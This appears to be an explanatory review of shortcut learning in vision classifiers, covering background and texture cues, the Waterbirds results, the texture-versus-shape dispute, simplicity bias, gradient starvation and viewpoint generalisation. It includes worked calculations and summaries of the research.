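# Shortcut learning in vision models and the masking of non-diagnostic cues

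## What are shortcuts and non-diagnostic cues?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. It learns from pictures that people have labelled, but ordinary training doesn't specify which part of a picture the label refers to. If most photographs of cows show a pasture, a rule that detects grass will label most of them correctly. Researchers call learning such rules shortcut learning. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed the resulting failure in a commercial recognition service, which found cows on alpine meadows but missed cows standing on a beach.

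The standard demonstration uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear on land, in front of a forest (*Just Train Twice*, 2021). Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network of the time, until it labelled every training image correctly. It then scored 97.3% on new images with the same mix of backgrounds, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, in a task where guessing gives 50%. With ordinary training, that combination is the waterbird on land, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023). Training accuracy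 did not reveal the problem, because the network had correctly labelled all 56 waterbirds on land among its 4,795 training images, evidently without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

These figures are now out of date for the benchmark. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90% accuracy on the worst combination, even with no exceptions in the training images, after a pre-training step designed to make the model ignore backgrounds. More recent measurements show that models without such treatment still respond to the background.

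### Cues and decision rules

A cue is any visible property of an image that a model could use to predict the label, such as the shape of a bird's bill, the colour of its plumage or the water behind it. A diagnostic cue is part of what defines the class or individual, so it stays valid when conditions change. A non-diagnostic cue predicts the label in the training images but does not define the class or individual. The water behind a gull is non-diagnostic because a gull photographed in a car park has the same label.

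A shortcut is the rule that a model builds on such a cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. The paper distinguishes them from two other kinds of rule that fit the training images. Overfitted rules fail on new images of the same kind. Shortcuts work on those images but fail on images that differ systematically from the training data, while the intended rule works on both.

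"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network learns to separate stars from moons. In training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would classify these images correctly: judge by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or use the location. The network learned the location, and its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons appeared elsewhere. The training images fit all three rules equally well, so the network could not have learned from them which rule was intended. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, would by design have avoided this shortcut.

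*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) defines a statistical counterpart to the diagnostic cue, called a stable feature. A feature is stable if the probability of the label given that feature is the same in every environment, and unstable otherwise. Stable features are usually the diagnostic ones, but a background that accompanied a species at every site ever photographed would look stable even though it isn't part of the animal.

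Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests are therefore needed. These use images from conditions absent from the training data, such as new viewpoints, backgrounds or sites. Beery and colleagues ran one with images from camera traps, the fixed cameras that biologists leave in the field. Their classifier mislabelled 19.06% of images from sites it had seen in training and 41.04% from new sites. However, an OOD failure does not by itself identify the cue at fault. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animal, the error fell to 8.14% at known sites and 19.56% at new ones, which is still more than double. The remaining gap could come from background left in the crop or from lighting, which also varies between sites.

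Ideally, a classifier is invariant to irrelevant factors such as background or viewpoint, meaning its response stays the same when they change. Invariance to the wrong factor is harmful, as when a rule that detects only grass gives the same response after the cow is removed. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a network may label an empty hillside as grazing sheep.

Masking means removing or covering a chosen part of an image. Masking a non-diagnostic cue in training images means the model must learn from what remains. When part of a test image is masked, the change in score indicates how much the model depended on that part.

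How conspicuous a cue is to a person is a poor guide to what to mask, because it doesn't determine how easily a network extracts the cue or whether the cue defines the class. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. This helped its predictions because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. The token has no diagnostic value, and a doctor studying the lungs has no reason to look at it. Object shape, by contrast, is obvious to people and usually diagnostic, yet standard networks rely heavily on surface texture and classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Other predictive patterns are so fine that people barely see them. Ease of learning also affects which cues a network uses. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the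 XOR Model* (2026) proves for one small network that a simple misleading cue can suppress a more complex true one.

### Four tests

Four kinds of test recur in this field. They differ in what the test images do with the suspected cue.

In a **matched test**, the non-diagnostic cue predicts the label as it did in training. Ordinary benchmarks are matched tests, so they cannot show whether a model uses a shortcut or the intended rule.

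In a **conflict test**, the cue points to a wrong class, as with a waterbird in a forest. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) reports such a test on vision-language encoders, which are networks trained to match pictures with captions. Across 23,176 composite images, the bird, its position and its size stayed fixed while the background changed. Moving birds from their usual type of background to the other type lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) varied the degree of conflict by pasting objects onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to entirely foreign. Top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the model's first guess is right) fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points between these extremes, and all 35 models showed the decline.

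A milder variant draws the background at random, so that it carries no information about the label. Pasting an object onto a new background lowers accuracy somewhat by itself, so *Noise or Signal* (2020) compares composites with backgrounds from the object's own class to composites with backgrounds from random classes, and calls the difference in accuracy the background gap. According to *LeVLJEPA* (2026), three current encoders lose 17 to 19 points of accuracy when a random background replaces the original, but they lose 6 to 7 points even when the new background comes from the right class. Their background gap is therefore 11 to 12 points.

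A **cue-removed test** masks the cue and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. When Bersch and colleagues placed objects on black, white or noise backgrounds, accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 points. Part of that drop may have occurred because the images were unusual, since natural photographs rarely show an object on plain black.

A **cue-alone test** instead keeps only the suspected cue. When Bersch and colleagues removed the object and filled the gap with plausible scenery, six representative models still averaged 13.3% top-1 accuracy, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The filling is necessary because a plain cut-out leaves a hole in the shape of the object, a problem that Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) encountered in images of jaguars in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) applies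 the same test to cues other than backgrounds, using coloured patches and tints that the experimenters had added to the images.

Natural photographs are poorer conflict tests than composites because an animal in an unusual place may also be small, distant or half hidden. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) compares models' accuracy on photographs of animals against common and uncommon backgrounds. For several models, the accuracy gap remained after the background was removed, so reliance on background cannot fully explain it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) likewise attributes most of one model's errors to confusion between similar classes.

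### A worked example

Suppose two classes are equally common. The background matches the label in 95% of the training images, and the object's shape alone gives the right answer in 90%. Suppose also that, within each class, whether the background is misleading is independent of whether the shape is misleading.

Under this condition the evidence from the two cues adds up on the scale of log-odds, as *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* derives. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). That gives

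- background: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94
- shape: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

If both cues point to the same class, the sum is 5.14, which corresponds to a probability of 99.4%. If they disagree, the background outweighs the shape by about 0.75, which gives the background's class a probability of 68% and the shape's class 32%. Counting cases gives the same result. In 1,000 training images, the cues disagree 140 times, and the background is right in 95 of these cases and the shape in 45. Even an ideal learner will therefore follow the background whenever the two conflict, and use the shape only to adjust its confidence.

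More data of the same kind would not help, because this rule is already the best possible for the training conditions. The table compares it with the rule of a learner that must rely on shape because the backgrounds in its training images were masked.

| Test | Ideal learner, full training images | Shape rule, background masked in training |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 95% | 90% |
| Background random | 50% | 90% |
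| Conflict | 0% | 90% |
| Cue removed | 90% | 90% |
| Cue alone | 95% | 50% |

Masking lowers accuracy by 5 points on matched images, but accuracy no longer depends on the background. If the background agrees with the label in a share *q* of the images encountered in use, the ideal learner scores *q* and the shape rule scores 90%. Masking therefore raises accuracy when *q* is below 90%, but lowers it by three points when *q* is 93%.

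The two learners are indistinguishable in the cue-removed row. The ideal learner has also learned the shape, and falls back on it when the background is blank (assuming it treats a blank as no evidence, which a real network may not do). A good score without the cue therefore shows that the model can use the diagnostic evidence, but not that this evidence outweighs the cue when both are present.

A high score on the cue alone can also be misread as proof that a network depends on that cue. In *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification*, Upadhyay, Algasov and colleagues (2026) tested the network MegaDescriptor on photographs of individual cows. It identified the right cow in 100% of the full images, 70.9% of the images with only shortcut cues, and 99.0% of the images with only the cow visible. The dataset evidently contains a strong non-diagnostic signal,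 but the network is almost as accurate without it.

Simulations confirm the arithmetic. In one experiment in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, a stable cue was right 75% of the time throughout. An unstable cue was right 95% of the time in one training set and 70% in another, but only 10% at test. A model trained the ordinary way scored 9.9% at test, while one trained with a method that penalises reliance on changing cues scored 74.9%. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a similar experiment with images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. Colour predicts the label in training, and the association reverses at test. An ideal rule based on the digit alone would score 75% in both training and test. Masking an unstable cue does lose information, because a cue that is wrong nine times out of ten is highly informative to anyone who knows that it has reversed.

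In real cases, different cues are often wrong on the same images, and a masked image may still contain other non-diagnostic cues. A network may also rely on the background even when shape is the better predictor, if the background is easier to extract.

The example also assumes that the background is the cue to remove. Researchers have to decide this for each task. The outline of a whale's fluke identifies the individual whale, but a jaguar's outline doesn't identify the individual jaguar. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues stress that the pattern of its coat does. The jaguar's outline would still be good evidence for telling it apart from a tapir. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore decide for each dataset whether outline is evidence or a shortcut, based on how animals of that species are identified, regardless of the model being tested.

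## Which cue does a network learn when several predict the label?

The ideal learner in the worked example follows the background because it is right more often than the shape. Real networks sometimes rely on a cue that is right less often, because it is easier to extract from the image. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how often it agrees with the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it.

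### Predictivity against availability

In photographs, it is hard to separate how well a cue predicts the label from how available it is. The forest behind a landbird predicts the label well, but it also fills most of the picture. Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data in which they could change one property and hold the other constant. Each example contained two hidden numbers, one for a shortcut cue and one for a "core" (diagnostic) cue. Both numbers tended to be positive in one class and negative in the other. The further the class averages were from zero, the more often the sign of the number matched the class. The researchers multiplied each number by an amplitude and added it to a 100-dimensional input along its own random direction. A larger amplitude makes a cue more available without making it more predictive.

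Even an ideal classifier would rely partly on the shortcut cue, as in the worked example. Hermann and colleagues subtracted this justified reliance from the network's measured reliance and called the difference shortcut bias. They fixed the predictivity of the core cue at 90%. When the shortcut cue was also right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on whichever cue had the larger amplitude. If the shortcut cue's amplitude was large enough, they favoured it even when it was the poorer predictor, as when it was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the amplitude of the core cue. Adding layers increased the bias.

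Size has a similar effect in images. In another experiment, each picture showed a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape encoded one of the two hidden numbers. A ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the circle when the circle covered four times the area of the square, even if the circle's colour predicted the label less reliably. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than objects, which may be one reason networks use them so readily.

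Hermann and colleagues then tested Waterbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 99% while raising the background's. Accuracy on conflict images fell much faster than it would for an ideal classifier, so predictivity alone could not explain the reliance on background. Accuracy on these images rose when the researchers made the background less available by enlarging the bird, turning the background grey or deleting parts of it. For the deletions, they divided the picture into a three-by-three grid with the bird in the centre and removed between one and eight of the surrounding cells. This partial masking suggests that a mask can change what a network relies on without hiding the whole cue.

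### The first step of gradient descent

A linear model shows how amplitude affects training. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, with both classes equally common. Cue *i* has a value *s*ᵢ of +1 or −1, which agrees with the label with probability *p*ᵢ, and it enters the input with amplitude *a*ᵢ. For two cues with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the output is

*f* = *w*₁*a*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂*s*₂

A positive output stands for class +1 and a negative output for class −1. Training minimises the average logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−*yf*)). Gradient descent lowers this loss by changing each weight in proportion to the average of

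*a*ᵢ · *ys*ᵢ · σ(−*yf*), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*t*))

The last factor is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class, and serves as an error signal. If all weights start at zero, the model gives each class a probability of ½, so the error signal is ½ for every image. The product *ys*ᵢ is +1 when the cue agrees with the label and −1 when it doesn't, which gives an average of 2*p*ᵢ − 1. After one step with learning rate η, the weight is therefore

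*w*ᵢ = (η/2) · *a*ᵢ(2*p*ᵢ − 1)

In the output, the amplitude multiplies this weight again. The size of the cue's contribution is

*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ = (η/2) · *a*ᵢ²(2*p*ᵢ − 1)

Suppose one cue has amplitude 3 and is right 80% of the time, while another has amplitude 1 and is right 95% of the time. Leaving out the common factor η/2, their contributions are

- less reliable cue: 3² × (2 × 0.80 − 1) = 5.4
- more reliable cue: 1² × (2 × 0.95 − 1) = 0.9

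After the first step, the model follows the poorer predictor whenever the two cues disagree.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the more reliable cue overtakes the other after roughly 50 steps. If the two cues make their errors independently within each class, the loss has a single minimum, where each cue contributes its log-odds: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 for the less reliable cue and ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 for the more reliable one. Amplitude doesn't affect these contributions, because the model can give a faint cue a larger weight. Availability therefore affects which cue this linear model learns first, but not the final result.

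Hermann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by analysing very wide networks with one hidden layer, using an approximation called the neural tangent kernel. In a linear network, they found no bias towards the more available cue. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, sensitivity is greater for the cue with the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the cue's amplitude and μ is the distance of the class average from zero, measured in standard deviations. Predictivities of 80% and 95% correspond to μ = 0.84 and μ = 1.64. With the example's amplitudes of 3 and 1, the products are 2.52 for the less reliable cue and 1.64 for the more reliable one. The theory predicts that a trained ReLU network is more sensitive to the poorer predictor, whereas the linear model eventually loses its bias towards that cue. The proof simplifies the ReLU formula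 and assumes little variation within each class, so it is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes a related threshold in a linear model whose true cue is always right. Learning on the exceptions, where the misleading cue is wrong, changes once the misleading cue's strength times (2*p* − 1) exceeds the true cue's strength. Unlike the formula above, this condition does not square strength, but in both, a strong cue can compensate for being less reliable.

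If both cues are always right, training does not correct the linear model's bias toward the more available cue. Each update changes the two weights in proportion to the cues' amplitudes, so with amplitudes of 3 and 1, the contributions stay at a ratio of 9 to 1 however long training lasts. In a conflict test, this model would follow the more available cue every time.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

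A cue can also be more available because it needs a simpler rule. Networks have a simplicity bias, meaning that they tend to learn simple rules even when more complex ones fit the training data equally well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measures a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that cue alone. In one of its artificial datasets, each coordinate was enough to predict the label perfectly. A single threshold on one coordinate separated the two classes, but on the others the classes alternated in five bands, so a classifier needed several thresholds.

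The experimenters then randomised some of the coordinates and measured the trained networks' AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Randomising the simple coordinate reduced the AUC to 0.5, the level of guessing, while randomising all the complex coordinates left it at 1.0. Unlike the ideal learner in the worked example, these networks could not use the complex coordinates when the simple one failed. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and increasing the number of complex coordinates did not change it.

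The same study used images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, pairing a zero with a car in one class and a one with a truck in the other. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the trained networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their predictions. Larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles did not change this. The 2026 paper reports a method, based on the top-ranked components of a network's spectrum, that produces networks that do use the photograph. Simplicity bias is therefore strong in standard training but can be avoided. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) formally defined the bias and showed that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer.

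Gradient starvation is one mechanism that could produce such results. Once a network has learned one cue, it makes few errors, and without errors there is little gradient from which to learn another. The linear model allows a calculation of the effect. Suppose the model has learned the first cue as well as it can and has not yet learned the second. It gives probability *p* to the class that the first cue indicates. On a share *p* of the images the cue is right, and the error signal is 1 − *p*. On the remaining images the cue is wrong, and the error signal is *p*. The average is

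*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

If two cues err independently, the gradient for the second cue is proportional to the average probability that a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy loss assigns to the wrong label. This probability is ½ at the start of training and falls as the classifier fits the first cue. Once the classifier has fitted a first cue that is right 80% of the time, the second cue still receives 64% of its initial gradient. That figure drops to 4% if the first cue is right 99% of the time, and approaches zero if it is always right. The classifier can still learn the second cue from a small gradient, given enough time, but a practical training run may end first.

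*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which one feature occurs in more training examples than another. The frequent feature reduces the gradient for the rare one and slows its learning. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows how sharp the effect can be by training a network with 500 hidden units to classify points in a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the two classes, and the network uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly makes the classes separable by the horizontal coordinate alone, and the network then ignores the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several kinds of regularisation did not make the network use the vertical coordinate again.

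Masking the first cue in an image counteracts starvation directly, because that cue then contributes nothing to the output. In the linear model, the error signal for a second cue that is still unlearned returns to ½, its value at the start of training. But the same applies to any other unlearned cue that remains visible, including non-diagnostic ones.

The amount of training data also affects whether a network learns a complex cue. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as data compression, where the best rule minimises the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to record the labels given that rule. A complex rule takes more bits to describe, but fewer bits per label if it predicts better. For example, a cue that is right 95% of the time leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty per label, and one that is right 99%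 of the time leaves 0.081. If the better rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives a smaller total after about 4,900 images. If both cues are equally predictive, the simpler rule always gives the smaller total, however much data of the same kind is added. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that networks moved between cues in the order the theory predicts. According to the theory, less data is sometimes better, because a small dataset can keep a network from learning a complex cue that is unreliable.

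The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, also affects which cue a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a newer optimiser called Muon on handwritten digits with an added pixel that predicts the label. Muon learns the two cues more evenly. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant cue, and SGD did better because it concentrated on the digit. When the pixel was bright, SGD concentrated on the pixel and Muon did better. Learning cues evenly therefore helps only if the dominant cue is the wrong one.

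The choice of remedy depends on whether a network has failed to learn the diagnostic cue or has learned it but gives it too little weight. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* points out that popular methods rely on untested assumptions about this. Deep Feature Reweighting, for example, assumes that the network has learned both cues and mainly uses the wrong one. If the misleading cue has suppressed the diagnostic one, as in the small network the paper analyses, a method that only reweights existing features would have little diagnostic information to use. Masking during training does not require the network to have already learned the diagnostic cue.

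### Cues that predict the label equally well

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, asked which cue networks use when all the cues predict the label equally well. They used DSprites, a set of simple shapes on a black background, and added colour. In the training images, colour, shape, size and orientation all varied together. One class might contain only small blue triangles at a certain angle, so any one property was enough to identify the class. They then tested the networks on every combination of the properties and checked which property the answers followed. With three classes, a network that used only colour would score 100% when they marked its answers by colour, and 33.3% when they marked them by any other property.

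The networks relied far more on colour than on any other cue. A fully connected network and a vision transformer (a network that compares patches across the whole image) used almost nothing else. A small convolutional network, ResNet-20, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The preference was stable over ten random initialisations. When colour no longer predicted the label, size became the dominant cue and the order of the rest stayed the same. Removing the leading cue is therefore not enough to make a network use the diagnostic one, since the next most available cue may also be non-diagnostic.

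The pattern was weaker in photographs of faces from the UTKFace dataset. Networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, when all three predicted the label equally well. None of these properties fully explained the networks' accuracy on matched images, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue.

They looked for the reason in the loss landscape, which describes how the loss varies with the network's weights. To find weights that used an unpopular cue such as orientation, they trained networks on all combinations of properties, with labels that followed only that cue. They then compared these solutions in several ways:

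- **Flatness.** Around a solution that used colour, they could change the weights considerably without raising the loss on the original training images. Around a solution that used orientation, the loss rose more steeply.
- **Basin of attraction.** They disturbed the weights of each solution and trained the network again on images in which all cues agreed. Networks that began with colour returned to it even after large disturbances. Networks that began with shape, size or orientation drifted to colour as the disturbance grew.
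- **Paths between solutions.** They connected a colour solution to an orientation solution by a curve of weights along which the loss on the original images stayed near zero. Networks on most of this curve used colour, and the switch came close to the orientation end.

These results suggest that many more settings of the weights implement a colour rule than an orientation rule, so training is more likely to find a colour rule. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the difference to complexity. They estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest ResNet-20 that could memorise its labels with under 1% error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. None of the networks they tried was large enough for orientation, which therefore needed more than 273,000. This ranking matches the order in which ResNet-20 used the cues.

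The explanation rests on a few cues, and the measurements do not fully agree. Shape had a larger basin of attraction than size, but the networks used size more. The number of parameters is also only a rough substitute for a rule's complexity, which is strictly the length of the shortest program that computes the rule. Nobody can calculate that length in general. The evidence is stronger for a broad preference for simple cues than for an exact ranking.

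### The dispute over texture and shape

In natural photographs, researchers cannot set predictivity and availability at will, and they disagree about which cues networks use. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) began the longest argument, over texture and shape, with *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 conflict images, including the cat with elephant skin, across 16 categories. People and networks then had to name a single category for each image.

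Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers and 22.1% of a ResNet-50's matched the shape. Three other convolutional networks (CNNs) also matched the texture more often than the shape. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue, which can be a large share. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) repeated the test with its own ResNet-50, whose answers matched the shape in 11.7% of the images, the texture in 48.4%, and neither in the remaining 40%.

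Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training images were responsible for the preference for texture. They tested networks that used only patches nine pixels square, without information about the patches' relative positions. The correct class was among such a network's top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Local patterns alone therefore predict the ImageNet label quite well. The researchers then repainted every training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape in 81% of its shape-or-texture decisions. The architecture had not changed, so it cannot by itself have caused the preference for texture.

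Hermann, Chen and Kornblith supported this conclusion with a more direct test. They trained networks on conflict images labeled by either shape or texture. One set of images showed large letters made of small copies of another letter, and the best possible score was the same for both tasks. The networks learned to classify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

Standard data augmentation is part of the cause. Augmentation alters the training images at random, and a common form crops each one to between 8% and 100% of its area. A small crop often cuts off the object's outline but keeps its surface, which makes shape a less reliable cue. Replacing random crops with central ones raised the share of shape decisions from 19.5% to 28.4% for a ResNet-50. Adding colour distortion, blur and noise, limiting the crops to at least 64% of the image and training for longer together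 raised it to 62.2%. Cutout, which covers a random square of each image, barely changed the share (21.4%).

Greater use of shape came with lower accuracy on ImageNet, which fell from 76.6% to 71.1% under the strongest combination, while accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the same classes rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. This is what we would expect from the worked example, since texture is informative on ordinary photographs and mostly absent from sketches. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith also recovered more shape information from a network's later layers than its decisions reflected, so the network had learned some of the cue it neglected, at least in the case of texture and shape.

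In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged the test itself. Style transfer copies small contours and colours along with the texture, so a "texture" answer may not rest on texture alone. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture covers a much larger area than the object's shape. This objection fits the experiments with circles and squares, where a larger area was enough to produce a bias. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues mention an earlier study in which networks classified more often by shape as the researchers faded the background texture. In the original test, people answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

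Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting each image into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the tiles. A six-by-six grid also broke up local shapes such as a paw or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

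| Suppressed cue | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% |

A network with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Modern training, with more varied augmentation and a longer schedule, considerably reduced the same architecture's reliance on local shape.

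The comparison between texture and local shape is less even than it appears in the table. The researchers measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, whereas shuffling six by six tiles left only 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on both cues would therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the tiles. Most of the test images were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Such images probably contain several cues that agree, which makes them easier to classify when one cue is removed. The 79.5% may therefore overstate how well the network performs without texture.

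The disagreement also stems partly from different definitions of texture. Geirhos and colleagues define it as any pattern whose statistics are the same across a region, which includes a crowd of bottles. Burgert and colleagues restrict it to repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and treat the contours of parts as local shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both approaches. In many conflict images, people disagreed about which texture they saw. Scoring answers as a ratio also gives a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The usual procedure considers only a few preselected classes, so it can credit a network with an answer that was not its top prediction. They also object that Burgert's group still relies on ratios and does not fully account for low-level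 texture.

Kim and colleagues' benchmark uses images designed to contain only shape or only texture, and scores how high the correct class ranks among all the network's guesses. On this benchmark, texture accounts for 0.49 of a standard ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the original conflict images. Kim and colleagues chose ten classes that people recognise by shape and ten that they recognise by texture, and removed the competition between cues that the older test was meant to measure, so the new figure does not show that the old one was wrong.

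The three groups in effect ran three of the tests described earlier. Geirhos and colleagues used a conflict test, which measures which cue outweighs the other. Burgert and colleagues used a cue-removed test, which measures how well the network performs with the remaining cues. Kim and colleagues used a cue-alone test, which measures how much the network can recognise from a single cue. These tests can give different results for the same network. Like the ideal learner with its background cue, a ResNet-50 can follow texture in most conflicts and still keep most of its accuracy when texture is reduced. Researchers have begun to word their claims accordingly. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses the conflict images to evaluate a network trained to favour edges. It cites Burgert and colleagues and describes the result as a shift in preference rather than a strict reduction in reliance on texture.

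The cues a network relies on also depend on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. Suppressing shape reduced performance most on everyday photographs. The networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, which often defines a field or a residential area. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets, probably because colour is informative in stained tissue and skin lesions. Masking or randomising texture or colour in aerial, satellite or medical images could therefore remove diagnostic evidence.

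## Why does recognition fail at viewpoints missing from training?

A new background changes only what surrounds a bird in an image, while a new viewpoint also changes how the bird looks. Some of its features look different, others disappear, and surfaces missing from the training images come into view. Recognition can therefore fail at a new viewpoint because the model relied on the background or because the bird's appearance changed, and masking can help only with the first problem.

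### Two causes of failure

Suppose a network learns to tell two teapots apart from photographs of their fronts. One has a round front outline and a dotted glaze, and the other a square front outline and a striped glaze. If the network relies on the outline, it may fail on side views, where the spout and handle change the outline. The glaze would still distinguish the teapots, but the network didn't rely on it, even though it was visible in the training images. Masking the outline during training, for example by cropping each photograph to the middle of the pot, would force the network to use the glaze.

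Suppose two white teapots differ from the front only in a flower painted on one of them. At the back, one has a chip and the other has a maker's stamp. The front views don't show which teapot has the chip. A car that appears only from the front in training and only from the rear in the test poses much the same problem. A mask removes pixels, so it cannot supply information missing from the photographs. The network needs more views of the object, or it must have learned from other objects how appearance changes with viewpoint.

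In *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out-of-distribution orientations*, Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2022) similarly point out that a dataset can show objects from only a few directions without creating a misleading association between an image feature and a category.

*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper and Harari, 2021) provides some evidence for the second cause. The networks tested, which included CNNs and transformers, recognised objects in some new orientations and did better when training included more familiar objects. But this improvement was limited to 2D rotations of familiar orientations. Rotating a photograph keeps the same surfaces in view, whereas turning an object away from the camera reveals new ones. Missing information would explain this pattern, but turning an object also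 distorts the surfaces that remain visible, which might explain it too.

### Holding out combinations of category and viewpoint

Other objects can supply some of the missing information. In *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) asked whether a network trained on a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side can recognise the Thunderbird from the side.

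The researchers arranged each dataset as a grid with one row per category and one column per viewpoint, and held out one cell in every row and column for the test. Training included every category and viewpoint, but never the tested pairs. One dataset contained rendered street scenes with five car models, seen from directions between front and side. The researchers divided these directions into five bins of 18 degrees, which gave 25 combinations of model and viewpoint. They also varied the cars' position, lighting and background. Other datasets contained photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and handwritten digits in different positions or sizes.

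Madan and colleagues then increased the number of combinations in training while keeping the number of images constant. With 3,400 images of cars, for example, ten combinations would have 340 images each and twenty would have 170. Accuracy on the held-out combinations rose substantially, while accuracy on new images of the trained combinations fell somewhat. Accuracy here is the geometric mean of the category and viewpoint accuracies, because the networks had to name both. Accuracy on each task alone did not always rise steadily, which they attribute to the random choice of combinations.

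The researchers tested whether adding combinations helped only because some of the new training views were close to the held-out ones. They started with the closest views and added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on the held-out combinations still rose, as did accuracy on views between the side and the back of the car, which were not in any model's training data.

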